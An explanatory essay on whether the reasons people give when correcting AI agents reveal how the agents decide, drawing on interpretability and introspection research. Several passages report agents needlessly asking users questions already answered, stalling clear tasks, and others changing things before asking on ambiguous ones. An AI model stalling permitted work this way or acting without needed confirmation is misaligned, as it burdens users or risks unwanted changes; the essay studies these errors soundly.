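# Do the reasons people give when correcting an AI agent capture how it decides?

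## What a correction and its rationale can tell us

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it act, for example by running code, searching files or sending messages. The model alone only turns text into text. It keeps no memory between calls, and Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) notes that it can produce a request to use a tool but needs other software to carry that out. This surrounding software, called the scaffold, supplies the model's instructions, selects what the model sees at each step, runs the tools and returns their results. Many engineers call it the harness, and some use the two words for different layers of it. According to Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, evaluating an agent always means evaluating the scaffold and the model working together. A trajectory is the ordered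 record of one run, with the agent's observations, written reasoning and actions.

People who supervise agents interrupt them when they dislike what they see. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, newer users interrupt about 5% of the agent's turns and experienced users about 9%, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). An interruption becomes a correction when the person changes or replaces an action that the agent took or was about to take. Often the person also gives a reason, called the rationale. Whether the rationale explains the agent's behavior depends on exactly what the person claimed.

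### One correction, three claims

*Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, 2026) begins with an example in which a user tells an agent to "ship the draft addressed to Sam." The workspace holds exactly one such draft, but the agent asks which one the user means. The mistake is minor, since the agent usually does the right thing one turn later, but a person has had to answer a question that the agent could have answered by checking the workspace.

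Asking unnecessary questions is a common error. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), a test of agents' side effects, the rate of unnecessary questions on clear tasks ranged from 2.6% to 17.3% across models. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer for different users, 53% of the 609 questions agents asked users were about a requirement the user had already stated. Four of the five small models that Zavattari and colleagues studied asked questions on more than 80% of clear requests, but the team had screened thirteen model families to find ones that made this error.

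Suppose the person overrides the question, orders the agent to ship the draft, and adds a sentence with "because" in it. The sentence can go on in at least three ways:

- "... because you should ask only if several items fit." This is a stated norm: what the agent should do, and when.
- "... because it thought there were two drafts." This is a stated cause: what in the agent produced the error.
- "... because I was tired of being asked." This is a claim about the corrector's reason, meaning whatever in fact led the person to step in.

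Testing the norm requires evidence from outside the agent about what users want, how much a needless question burdens them, how much harm a wrong shipment does, and how well the rule works in further cases. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) uses a similar norm, that a model should ask only when the answer will change the result. The two rules agree about Sam's draft but not about a workspace with two identical copies, where the first would allow a question because several items fit and the second would not because the answer would change nothing. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) adds that the agent should look a record up when a read-only search can settle the matter and ask the user when none can. A corrector who writes one sentence about one case has probably not chosen among these rules. The rule also has to work in cases where the agent should ask. On the ambiguous tasks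 in *Task Success Is Not Enough*, agents changed something before asking in 38.8% of 495 runs, so a norm that merely suppressed questions would make this second common error worse.

A stated cause is a claim about the agent's decision process, the computation that turned its input into an action. "It thought there were two drafts" is true only if the model internally represented two matching drafts and that representation led it to ask its question. If so, the question should disappear when a researcher alters the representation. Other causes would produce much the same trajectory. Training may have made the model ask before any step it cannot undo, or the scaffold's standing instructions may require confirmation. The form of a tool's output can also matter. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, agents went ahead far more often when a lookup included a second match only in its count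 than when it listed that match.

Zavattari and colleagues traced a related error to the scaffold. Three models repeated a question that the user had already answered, at rates of 45 to 67%, but stopped once the scaffold showed them their own previous question. An onlooker would naturally have said that the agent ignored the answer. The team also studied needless questions like the one about Sam's draft, and their measurements inside the models contradicted the obvious explanation in four of the five model families.

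The corrector's reason is a fact about the person, and a record of when they step in would be evidence of it. Someone who corrects out of fatigue may let the first needless question of the morning pass but override the tenth, while someone who acts on the norm would override both. The person's own report is also evidence, though people know their own reasons imperfectly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*, most contemporary philosophers start by distinguishing normative reasons, which favour or justify an action in the eyes of a well-informed, impartial observer, from motivating reasons, which the person takes to favour the action and which guide them in it. Another entry in the encyclopedia with the same title describes Galahad, who sticks pins in the Paraguayan flag because he mistakenly believes this serves his indefensible ends. His reasons explain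 his action but don't justify it. Tiredness can likewise explain a correction without showing that the agent did anything wrong.

People also interrupt agents for mixed reasons. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions from Claude Code, Anthropic found that 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, hanging or excessive. Claude classified the interruptions, so these figures are inferences about people's reasons.

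Any of the three claims can be true while the others are false. Suppose the model registered only one draft but asked anyway, out of a trained habit of caution. The norm is then right, but the stated cause is wrong. Suppose instead that it did register two drafts, because an old copy was still in its search results, and the corrector concluded that agents should never ask about drafts. The cause is then right, but the norm will fail when Sam has two drafts waiting. Or suppose a tired person overrides a question about two different Sams. The person really is tired, but the agent was right to ask. Everyday rationales also combine the claims. "It should have known there was only one" contains both a norm and a diagnosis, and a reader who agrees with the norm can easily accept the diagnosis too.

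### Faithful and plausible explanations

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) use "plausibility" for how convincing an explanation of an AI model is to people and "faithfulness" for how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process. They imagine a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's reasoning. In that situation, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind. In a rationale for a correction, the two terms apply to the stated cause. A norm cannot be faithful to the agent's process because it does not describe that process.

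Jacovi and Goldberg also exclude human judgement from tests of faithfulness. They argue that people cannot tell whether an explanation matches a model unless they already understand the model, in which case they would not need the explanation. They also reject human-written reference answers, because these reflect people's beliefs about what the model *should* do. Taken strictly, this means a corrector's explanation cannot prove what caused the agent's decision. The corrector can still supply a hypothesis, and a person can still read the result of an experiment on the model. Jacovi and Goldberg also want faithfulness judged by degree rather than as a yes or no. Since every explanation simplifies, they would ask whether it is faithful enough to be useful for a given model, task or input.

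A corrector usually sees only the trajectory and has to infer what caused it, because different processes can produce the same trajectory. For example, one agent might ask a question because it miscounted the matching drafts, while another asks before every shipment, whatever the count. On Sam's draft both write the same question, and only testing them on other requests or examining the models' internals would distinguish them. An agent's written reasoning is weaker evidence of the cause than it seems, because it is another output of the same model. A line such as "I see two drafts" may have influenced the question or only accompanied it.

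People tend to make that inference the same way they explain each other's behavior, by linking causes to beliefs and goals, as in "she drank the water because she was thirsty". *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes users doing this with models. A user who sees a system consistently translate "doctor" with masculine forms may conclude that it believes all doctors are male, though the system has no explicit beliefs. "It thought there were two drafts" attributes a belief in the same way.

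Such readings can be wrong even when the reader sees all the text that a decision rested on. Jacovi and Goldberg examined classifiers built in two parts, where the first part picks words out of a document and the second decides from those words alone. They trained a separate program to guess the decision using only the positions of the chosen words. On a news-sorting task where chance is 25%, it guessed right 35 to 42% of the time. They note that this does not prove that the classifier used the positions, but a reader cannot be sure that it relied on the meaning of the words.

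### Rationalization and the Frogger studies

Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017) set out to produce plausible explanations in *Rationalization*, which introduced "AI rationalization", meaning explaining an agent's behaviour as if a human had performed it. They started from the observation that people sometimes lack full conscious access to their reasons and make up a plausible account when pressed, and that others still accept such accounts as giving some insight.

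They used Frogger, an arcade game in which a frog crosses a road and a river. Twelve players thought aloud as they played and then matched their remarks to their moves, producing 225 action-explanation pairs. The team used these pairs to write a grammar, a set of rules that could generate similar sentences for every situation in the game, and trained a translation network to turn a situation and a move into such a sentence. In situations outside the training set, the network's sentence fitted the right rule 69 to 80% of the time, depending on the map. A baseline that always chose the most common rule was right 17 to 20% of the time.

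That score measures agreement with what a player would say at that point in the game. Many game-playing agents choose moves using learned estimates of future reward. In the paper's own example, an explanation from such an agent could be that the action had the highest value in the given state. Few people would find that satisfying. When 53 people watched three robots do the same task in identical ways, they most often ranked the rationalizing robot first for satisfaction, ahead of one that announced its moves ("I will move right") and one that only printed numbers. One participant spoke of getting into the robot's mind, but the robot's words came from a network that had learned to imitate human players' remarks.

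In its next study, the team dropped the grammar and collected much more speech. For *Automated Rationale Generation*, Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019) had 60 people play a version of Frogger that paused for ten seconds after each move and switched on the microphone so the player could explain it. Software transcribed the speech, and players could edit the text immediately and again after the game. This produced more than 2,000 explained moves. The new network received the layout of the board, the frog's position, the latest move and the number of lives left, none of which records how an agent chose the move. The team wrote that its rationales "don't literally expose the inner workings of an intelligent system", and made the same point in *Learning to Generate Natural Language Rationales for Game Playing Agents*, which drew on the same data.

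The user studies measured people's impressions of the rationales. In the first, 128 participants watched five videos of single moves, each with three rationales: the network's, a human explanation that three researchers agreed was best, and a random one from the collection. Participants rated whether each rationale gave them confidence in the character, looked human, justified the move and helped them understand it. The network's rationales scored higher than the random ones on all four ratings but lower than the best human ones. The moves in the videos came from human players, so there was no agent's decision process for the rationales to match.

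In the second study, 65 people compared two versions of the network, one that saw only the squares around the frog and one that saw the whole board. When asked which style they would want from a robot that had just made a mistake, 46 chose the whole-board version and 17 chose the other. One participant wrote, "I could then fix a problem within that reasoning". This participant wanted to use the text to repair a robot, although no link had been established between the text and whatever needed repair.

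A corrector's stated cause is a further step removed from the decision it explains. The Frogger players explained their own moves, whereas a corrector is an outside observer explaining a system's move after the fact.

### Diagnosing, specifying and training

Engineers can learn from corrections that come without reasons. In interactive imitation learning, an expert watches a learner act and supplies the right action where the learner goes wrong. Engineers add the situation and the corrected action to the training data, and further training makes that action more likely in similar situations. Sam's draft would be recorded in that data as the request, the contents of the workspace and the command to ship. Zavattari and colleagues propose treating the correction as a measurement instead, a label on the moment when the model's computation led to something a supervisor had to undo. A rationale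 adds words to that label, and how far we can rely on them depends on what we use them for.

To diagnose an agent's mistake, engineers need a rationale that states its cause faithfully. If they believe that the agent "thought there were two drafts", they will work on its ability to tell clear requests from ambiguous ones. If the model already told them apart and asked anyway, they will be improving a part that was not broken. They can't detect this from the norm in the same rationale, because the norm can be sound even when the stated cause is wrong.

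Specifying means writing down what the agent should do, for instance in its standing instructions. This requires the stated norm to be right, but the cause can be wrong or missing. Once the norm has held up on other cases, it also matters little why the corrector stepped in, since a tired person can still state a good rule.

When a developer trains a model on corrected actions, the norm must be right for the case at hand, because the replacement action follows it. The corrector's reason also matters, because it helps show whether the agent made an error at all. In Anthropic's sample, 7% of interruptions came from people who had received enough help to proceed alone, another 7% from people who wanted to take the next step themselves, and 5% from people who changed the requirements midway. Training on all of these as corrections would steer the model away from actions nobody had objected to.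 The stated cause affects this kind of training only if the developer includes the rationale's words in the training text, in which case the model is also trained on any false cause they give.

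## How well people know their own reasons

Psychologists have disputed for about fifty years how well people can report their own motives. The dispute applies even to a supervisor who overrides the agent's question about Sam's draft and seems well placed to say whether the motive was the norm ("ask only if several items fit") or tiredness. Some of the psychologists' experiments planted an influence and checked whether people noticed it. Others recorded many choices, inferred what the person had given weight to, and compared that with the person's own account.

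### The stocking experiment

Nisbett and Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their evaluations and choices. In their best-known study, they posed as consumer researchers and asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, yet nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewers asked about position directly, almost everyone denied that it had mattered.

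Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain a choice by judging which causes are plausible, rather than by remembering how they made it. For example, knit, sheerness and weave are plausible reasons for liking a pair of stockings, but its position on a table is not. People learn which causes are plausible largely from their culture, so an onlooker from the same culture should give much the same explanation as the person who chose.

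Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this prediction. Women read the file of an applicant for a counseling job. The experimenters varied five facts in the file, such as whether the applicant had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The readers rated the applicant on four qualities and said how much each fact had affected each rating. Observers, who saw only short descriptions of the facts, predicted the effects. For ratings of intelligence, the readers' accounts correlated 0.94 with the true effects, and the observers' predictions correlated 0.98. For liking, sympathy and flexibility, the readers' correlations were −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11, and the observers did about as badly. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that an accurate report shows awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's. Critics later reanalyzed the data with other statistical tests and found evidence that the readers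 had some access to their own mental processes.

Nisbett and Wilson also limited their claim. They had deliberately chosen situations where they expected people to be wrong. A planted influence may have been only one of several causes, so someone who named another could have been right about a more important one. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. The studies also could not show that people are never accurate. To test that, they wrote, researchers would have to interrupt a process as it happened or tell people beforehand to pay attention to it.

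*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), an article in the journal *Philosophy*, argues that sceptics have misread the stocking case in two ways. They expect introspection to reveal the causes of a mental process, when its proper target is the process itself. They also confuse introspection with reasoning and with looking back. On this view, a shopper might correctly report comparing the stockings and finding the last pair finer, without knowing that its position made it seem finer.

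This is a fair limit on what the experiment shows about introspection, but it is less reassuring for someone who collects rationales, because a claim about the corrector's reason is a claim about what caused the correction. A supervisor may truthfully report thinking "this question is pointless" and still be unable to tell whether they would have accepted the same question at nine in the morning.

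### Choice blindness

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes a later experiment in which Johansson and colleagues (2005) asked people to choose between faces, then secretly swapped the chosen face for the other. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. When they missed a swap, they gave detailed, confident reasons for a choice they had not made. Psychologists call this choice blindness. It is weaker for moral and political attitudes, where people noticed 33 to 50% of the changes.

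Wu applied the method to annotators, who compare AI responses so that developers can train models on their preferences. Fifty people recruited online each read 20 prompts and picked the better of two responses to each. On some trials, they then saw only the chosen response on a new page and were asked to justify their choice in writing. Four times per person, 200 times in all, the page instead showed the rejected response under a heading that identified it as the annotator's choice. Annotators objected in 18 cases, so 91% of the swaps went undetected. Thirty-nine of the 50 people missed all four.

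Wu sorted the remaining 182 justifications by which response they described. In 42 cases the annotator based their reasons on the swapped text. One annotator had chosen an answer that explained why Lucifer is associated with the planet Venus. The page then displayed an answer that called Lucifer a planet, and the annotator praised its "specific and accurate information". In 69 cases the justification matched the response the annotator had originally chosen, even though the other one was on the screen. The other 71, such as "Good response. I like it", were too vague to match either.

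The headline figure of 91% counts failures to object. Only 21% of the swaps led to reasons that clearly came from the wrong text, and a larger share led to reasons that fitted the person's real choice. Some annotators may also have noticed something and kept quiet, since nine who had not objected to any swap described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. The figure also doesn't estimate how many ordinary preference labels are wrong, because nobody swaps the responses in ordinary work. The experiment does show that people can write a normal-looking reason for a choice they did not make. The undetected justifications matched genuine ones in length and in the time people took, so a team could not use length or time to filter them out.

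Wu's sample was small, and language models did the initial coding of the justifications. The page hid the alternative response, while professional annotation tools often keep both responses visible. The annotators were comparing unfamiliar texts that mattered little to them. They agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing, so many of their preferences may have been weak.

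The participants were not correcting an agent, either. A supervisor who types "ship the draft" wrote the replacement action and can see what it does, so they would probably notice more often if someone swapped in a different command, but Wu did not test this. The study's task was closer to that of a reviewer who clicks through dozens of an agent's proposed actions, approving or rejecting each, and later has to explain a decision from the log.

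### Reported and fitted weights

Experiments with planted influences show that people can be wrong about their reasons, but such experiments are not a good way to measure how often this happens. Researchers can get a better idea by recording many of a person's choices, estimating how much each consideration affected those choices, and comparing the estimates with how much the person says each one mattered.

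Suppose a supervisor receives 120 questions from an agent over several days and overrides half of them. Some questions are needless, because only one draft fits the request, and others are needed. Some come early in the day and some late. These invented counts show the overrides:

| | Early in the day | Late in the day |
|---|---|---|
| Needed question | 6 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| Needless question | 10 of 30 | 24 of 30 |

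A logistic model describes the odds of an override, meaning the chance that the supervisor overrides the question divided by the chance that they let it stand:

ln(odds of override) = b₀ + b₁ × needless + b₂ × late

Here "needless" and "late" are each 1 if true and 0 if false. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of equation for choices between kidney patients.

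Early in the day, the odds are 6 to 24, or 1/4, for a needed question and 10 to 20, or 1/2, for a needless one. Late in the day, they are 2 and 4. Needlessness therefore doubles the odds at either time of day, and lateness multiplies them by eight for both kinds of question. The fitted weights are ln 2 ≈ 0.69 for needlessness and ln 8 ≈ 2.08 for lateness, which are 25% and 75% of their total.

Suppose the supervisor, asked to divide 100 points between the two considerations, gives 80 to needlessness and 20 to the time of day. This ranking is backwards, because the norm against needless questions, though it may be sound, explains less of the supervisor's behavior than the time of day does. A developer who trained on all 60 overrides would penalize the agent for 26 questions it was right to ask.

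If every needless question had come late in the day and every needed one early, no model could separate the two influences. The questions the supervisor received were mixed enough to avoid this problem, but "late" might still stand for something else, such as an approaching deadline. A fitted weight summarizes a pattern of choices, and researchers still have to argue that it matches what went on in the person's head.

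### People who knew how they chose

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, *Nature Communications*, 2025) made this comparison in five studies with 1,144 participants. They argue that researchers in the 1970s and 1980s underestimated people's self-knowledge by assuming that everyone weighs all the attributes of an option and adds them up. Only 40% of participants in the new studies chose that way. The rest used shortcuts, such as choosing based on a single attribute. If a researcher fits the wrong model, an accurate account of a shortcut looks like a mistake.

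In three of the studies, each participant made 100 choices between two options that differed on nine attributes. Two used hypothetical homes to rent, with attributes such as size and nearby traffic. The other used real films, and participants had to watch the trailer of one they had chosen. After making their choices, participants in all three studies reported how much weight they had given each attribute and whether they had used each of three common shortcuts. The team fitted several models to each person's choices and compared the best-fitting weights with the reported ones.

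In the remaining two studies, new participants acted as observers. Each saw all the choices of one earlier participant and tried to report that person's weights and method. Unlike the original participants, the observers earned a bonus for accuracy.

| Study | Who reported the weights | Average correlation with the fitted weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1A, homes | The people who chose | 0.80 |
| 1B, homes, with different choices for each person | The people who chose | 0.86 |
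| 2, films | The people who chose | 0.57 |
| 3A, homes | Observers of people from 1A | 0.63 |
| 3B, films | Observers of people from 2 | 0.32 |

About half of the participants in the home studies relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report accurately. The averages for the first three studies were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52 without these participants. Participants found it harder to describe their method. Between 35% and 47% identified the exact combination of shortcuts they had used, compared with about 17% expected from guessing.

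The most important result is that people described their own weights more accurately than observers did, because Nisbett and Wilson had set this as the test. For homes, people's reports of their own weights explained twice as much of the variation in the fitted weights as observers' reports did, and for films five times as much. Observers who resembled the chooser demographically did no better than others, which counts against the explanation that people hold accurate theories about their own kind of person, such as how city dwellers feel about giving up space for location. Morris and colleagues consider direct introspection the plausible explanation. The result also surprised specialists. When the team described the home study to 147 decision scientists, the scientists predicted an average correlation of 0.44, and only three guessed 0.80 or higher.

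Individuals' accuracy still ranged from near perfect to worse than chance. No trait the team measured predicted this accuracy, including people's own ratings of how well they understood themselves. So a supervisor's confidence in their self-knowledge is a poor reason to trust it.

The design also made accuracy easier than it would be for most people correcting an AI agent. The experimenters told participants beforehand to pay attention to how they chose, and the questions afterwards named every attribute. Participants described a policy they had applied 100 times, while a rationale usually explains one decision. And a correlation across nine listed attributes cannot reveal the influence of anything not on the list. Someone could report the weights of size and traffic perfectly without knowing that they also favored whichever option was on the right. The findings of the stocking experiment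 and these studies can therefore both be correct.

*Quantifying accuracy and bias in motive introspection*, a preprint of five experiments with 2,191 people, found similar results for motives. People's reports of how much they wanted various outcomes correlated strongly with their choices and were more accurate than observers' inferences. When the experimenters shifted people's preferences, the reports shifted too. However, people whose motives fell short of their own standards tended to misreport how much they cared about others.

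Keswani and colleagues found a different distortion in moral choices. Their participants repeatedly decided which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, given eight facts about each, such as years on the waiting list and number of dependents. On average, people changed their answer to a repeated case 6 to 20% of the time. The 132 participants who completed all five sessions then scored and ranked each fact's importance, and the team compared these reports with weights estimated from the participants' choices.

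The reported scores were furthest from the fitted weights among the people whose answers were most stable. These people relied on very few facts but said that more had mattered. The difference between groups was only borderline significant, and it did not appear in how people ranked the facts or described their strategy in words. If it holds up, people who correct an agent consistently do not necessarily know how they decide. A supervisor might use one simple rule to override every question about drafts, yet sincerely describe carefully balancing urgency, cost and risk.

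### General priorities and concrete requests

The comparison gets harder when people talk in general terms. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analyzed PRISM, a public dataset collected in late 2023. Its 1,396 participants first said how important qualities such as factuality, creativity and safety were to them in AI responses. They then rated 29,347 responses from 21 language models, usually several to the same prompt. The researchers measured twelve features of each response. They designed seven to stand for qualities in the survey, for example by counting numbers and capitalized words as a sign of factual content. The survey had not asked about the other five, such as length.

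Of the twelve text features, length had the strongest association with ratings. A response one standard deviation longer than its rivals scored 5.56 points higher on a 100-point scale, other things equal. People's stated priorities barely predicted how they responded to the matching text features. When someone valued a quality one standard deviation more, the weight on its feature rose by an average of 0.09 points, which the team could not distinguish from zero.

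This might mean that people do not know what they value, but the text features were also poor measures of the qualities they were meant to represent. For instance, the count of numbers and capitalized words had almost no relation to whether participants found a response factual. Chen and colleagues therefore tried another measure, which was how other participants had perceived the model that wrote the response. People who cared more about a quality gave higher ratings to models that others considered strong on it, with an average effect of 0.93 points. The effect disappeared when the researchers matched each priority with the wrong quality. This measure may have worked better partly because averaging over many raters reduces noise. Still, the result suggests that a mismatch with one measured feature is not enough to show that a corrector's account is false.

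Concrete requests were more informative about how much weight people gave to length. The team searched participants' written feedback for requests for shorter or longer answers. People who more often asked for shorter ones gave length less weight in their *other* conversations. A difference of one standard deviation in such requests was associated with a weight 0.78 points lower, about a seventh of the weight's average size. The relation also held when the researchers used only requests from earlier conversations. It did not appear within the conversation where the person made the request, so these requests are better evidence of a lasting taste than of the reason for any single rating. The search found only about a fifth of the requests that a human coder identified.

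After each conversation, participants also rated how much each quality had mattered in choosing their favorite response. These ratings closely tracked their impressions of the response, but hardly tracked its measured features at all. Someone who says "I chose it because it was informative" may be describing a real impression without knowing that the response's length helped create it. This resembles the *Philosophy* article's distinction between a process and its causes. The evidence is limited because people gave their impressions and their reasons in the same sitting, after they had chosen.

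Fitted weights are also unreliable when each person supplies few choices, as in PRISM, where participants had a median of six conversations each. When the researchers split each person's conversations in half and estimated the weights separately from each half, the two sets correlated at only 0.021 on average. Simulations produced similarly low correlations even when they included real, stable differences between people. Morris and colleagues, by contrast, had 100 choices from each person, made under controlled conditions. Six corrections from a supervisor are too few to check the reasons that supervisor gives, but a team can still look for patterns across many supervisors.

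### When to trust a corrector's account

Nisbett and Wilson expected people to be right about what influenced them when the real influence comes easily to mind, is a plausible cause and has few plausible rivals. Sam's draft could be such a case. If the workspace plainly holds one draft and the agent asks which one, a supervisor who says "there was only one" is probably giving the real reason. Nisbett and Wilson also expected people to be accurate when they have learned explicit rules for a decision and get regular feedback on whether they follow them, as auto mechanics do. They attributed this accuracy to knowledge of the rules rather than introspection, but an accurate report is useful to someone collecting rationales either way.

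They expected people to make more errors about their reasons as time passes, and when the influence is something people rarely think of as a cause, such as the order of events or something that failed to happen. A question may seem more irritating after a run of needless ones, for example. A supervisor may also override an agent partly because it has reported no progress for ten minutes, then explain the override by the last thing it wrote. People also look for causes as large as their effects. Insomniacs blamed stress and overlooked an overheated room, and a supervisor who has stopped a whole run may prefer a serious reason to a petty one. The findings on self-image suggest that people also tend to favour principled reasons, so an admission such as "I was tired of being asked" may be more believable than a norm that makes the same override look careful.

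A person also needs to have a settled reason before they can report it. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that annotators often lack one, especially on contested questions of value, and make up a preference on the spot or answer only because the task requires it. In the data they examined, removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. They would trust a preference more if it stayed the same over time and across different wordings, and if it predicted what the person chose. A team could test a corrector in a similar way by showing them the same agent action again a week later. A consistent answer would not prove that the stated reason was the real one, but an unexplained reversal would cast doubt on it.

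All this evidence concerns people explaining their own choices. A corrector who says that the agent "thought there were two drafts" is explaining someone else's choice, as the observers in these experiments did, and lacks whatever private access the chooser has. Even Nisbett and Wilson granted that people know what they were attending to and what they intended, and an observer has to guess at both. The observers in the study by Morris and colleagues had 100 choices to learn from, a financial incentive and a fellow human to understand, and they still did worse than the people they watched. A corrector often has a single trajectory from a language model, whose workings may not resemble a person's. Supervisors may know that a question annoyed them because only one draft fitted, and still be guessing about why the agent asked it.

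## When to ask, what to show and what to ask

A team that collects rationales can do little about how well supervisors know their own reasons, but it does choose when to ask for a reason, what the supervisor has seen by then, and how to word the question. Each of these choices can change what an honest supervisor writes.

### Thinking aloud, asking at once and asking later

*Protocol Analysis* (1993), by the psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, is the classic guide to which verbal reports to trust. They argued that people can accurately report what they are attending to at the moment, because the thought is already in short-term memory and they only have to voice it. Asking people to explain or justify their thinking is riskier, because they then look for information they were not using, which can change how they do the task. Just after a short task, people can still recall much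 of what they were thinking. Later, they have to retrieve it from long-term memory, and they fill the gaps by inference.

On this account, a supervisor who mutters "there's only one draft" when the agent's question appears gives better evidence of what prompted the override than one who writes a paragraph about it the next day. But the remark doesn't include a norm, so a team that wants one still has to ask for it.

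A recent dataset shows what thinking aloud captures and misses. For *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) recorded people playing ARC-AGI-3, a set of games without instructions in which players must work out both the rules and the goal. They wanted speech because a player who keeps pushing an object may be experimenting, carrying out a solution or persisting in a wrong belief. They asked players to say everything that went through their minds and told them that detail mattered more than speed. After about ten seconds of silence, a message reminded players to keep talking. The dataset covers 144 completed games by 64 people.

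The recordings preserved beliefs that players later gave up. One player thought that a shape had to enter another shape before its length could change, then found that clicking its white endpoint was enough and retracted the first explanation. An interview at the end might have produced only the correct rule. Players also said 79 times that they did not understand a rule and offered no explanation.

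Players still left much unsaid, sometimes expressing an insight only as an interjection, so the researchers had to infer the rest from their next moves. The researchers found 15 settled but wrong conclusions about the rules in the human recordings, compared with 593 in 119 successful records from language-model agents. They suggest that part of the gap exists because people often don't say what they believe, whereas the agents' records include it. In half of the human recordings, players described a rule without all its conditions, timing or amounts, such as saying that an enemy follows the player's path without mentioning the delay. A supervisor who states a norm in the middle of a task will probably leave out its exceptions too.

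The three timings also make different demands on attention. Thinking aloud takes attention the whole time, including the long stretches when the agent does nothing wrong, and a person supervising several agents could hardly keep it up. Asking right after each correction interrupts the supervisor just when they want to get on with the work. The Frogger researchers could pause the game, but pausing a live agent may not be possible. Asking later avoids interrupting the work, but the supervisor then has to reconstruct the situation from a log. The log can also mislead them, since people often justify whatever a record presents as their choice.

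It is unclear how much accuracy is lost when people explain their corrections of an AI agent an hour or a day later. A reasonable compromise is to ask supervisors for a few words about what was wrong when they make the correction, then ask for the norm and the cause at the next natural pause, with the trajectory and their first words on the screen. Having supervisors think aloud suits a small pilot, where a team wants to learn what they notice before deciding what to ask everyone.

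### What the corrector believes about the world

A prompt and honest report can still mislead if the corrector is wrong about the situation. Shaheen, West and Zhang tested this in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning* with 211 people, nearly all from one university. Participants helped a character, Elfie, plan a route across a grid to a cookie without falling into holes. Some saw maps of dry grass and others saw maps of ice. The experimenters then told a random half of each group that the ground was stable and the other half that it was slippery and sloped towards the holes. Everyone had the same goal, and nobody saw Elfie walk a planned route.

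Participants rated how likely Elfie was to slip on a path along the edge. They then gave feedback in three ways: choosing between two routes, dragging points on a planned route to correct it, and placing obstacles that stopped a plan and forced a new one. A higher feedback score meant the resulting routes were closer to the best routes for slippery ground.

The analysis splits the influence of the instruction into steps. Call *a* the effect of the reassuring instruction on rated danger, and *b* the change in feedback that went with each unit of rated danger among people who had read the same instruction. The part of the effect that runs through belief is then:

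effect through belief = a × b

On grass this effect was −1.326 × 0.448 ≈ −0.59, and on ice −0.918 × 0.356 ≈ −0.33, both in standard deviations of the feedback score. People who believed the ground was firm moved the routes closer to the edge. The researchers found no sign that the effect differed between the three kinds of feedback, so a team cannot avoid it by collecting corrections instead of preferences.

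The instruction also had an effect of −0.48 on grass and −0.66 on ice that the danger rating did not account for. This may be because a single rating measures belief too coarsely, or because some people did what they thought the experimenters wanted, although the instructions described the ground and did not recommend a route. The experimenters also randomized the instruction, not the belief, so *b* is based on a correlation. Few real misconceptions are as stark as the contrast between "stable" and "extremely slippery".

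Participants did not write reasons, but someone who wants Elfie to avoid falling and thinks the edge is slippery would probably write, sincerely, only that Elfie should keep away from edges. A reader who knows that the ground is firm may then think this person prefers long routes. Shaheen and colleagues warn that a learning system can make this mistake.

The same thing can happen with Sam's draft. Suppose the supervisor believes that anyone can recall a shipped draft within an hour, and writes "just ship it, don't ask". If drafts can't be recalled, the supervisor would have wanted the agent to ask, had they known. They report their reason accurately and consistently act on the false belief, so comparing their stated and fitted weights would not expose the problem. Only someone who knows how shipping works would notice. Watching the agent's results may not help either, because, as Shaheen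 and colleagues point out, a cautious person can keep stopping an agent before it takes the step that would show there was no danger.

### What the corrector believes about the agent

People also judge an action by what they think the agent can do. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. The short road is better for a car that drives perfectly and worse for one that sometimes swerves, so a person's preference depends on how well they think the car drives.

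The team tested whether such beliefs change real preferences. One group watched a video of a simulated car driving well, a second watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. All the clips showed legal driving, but in each pair one car drove faster and the other more cautiously. After attention checks and balancing, 46 people remained in each group.

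People who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more strongly than people who had seen good driving did (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. Cliff's delta is the chance that a random member of one group scores higher than a random member of the other, minus the chance of the reverse. The group without a video did not differ reliably from either of the other groups. The analysis used only answers that people gave with extreme confidence.

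Simulations in the same paper indicate that a labeler's wrong belief about the agent can lead to worse results when a developer trains on the preferences. In a small grid world with cliffs, an agent that always carried out its chosen move earned an average return of 7.92 when the simulated labeler knew this, but 3.47 when the labeler assumed that it moved at random half the time. When the agent did move at random half the time, the average return was −7.36 with a labeler who knew this and −8.45 with one who assumed that the agent always carried out its chosen move. The correct belief gave the best result at three of the four noise levels tested.

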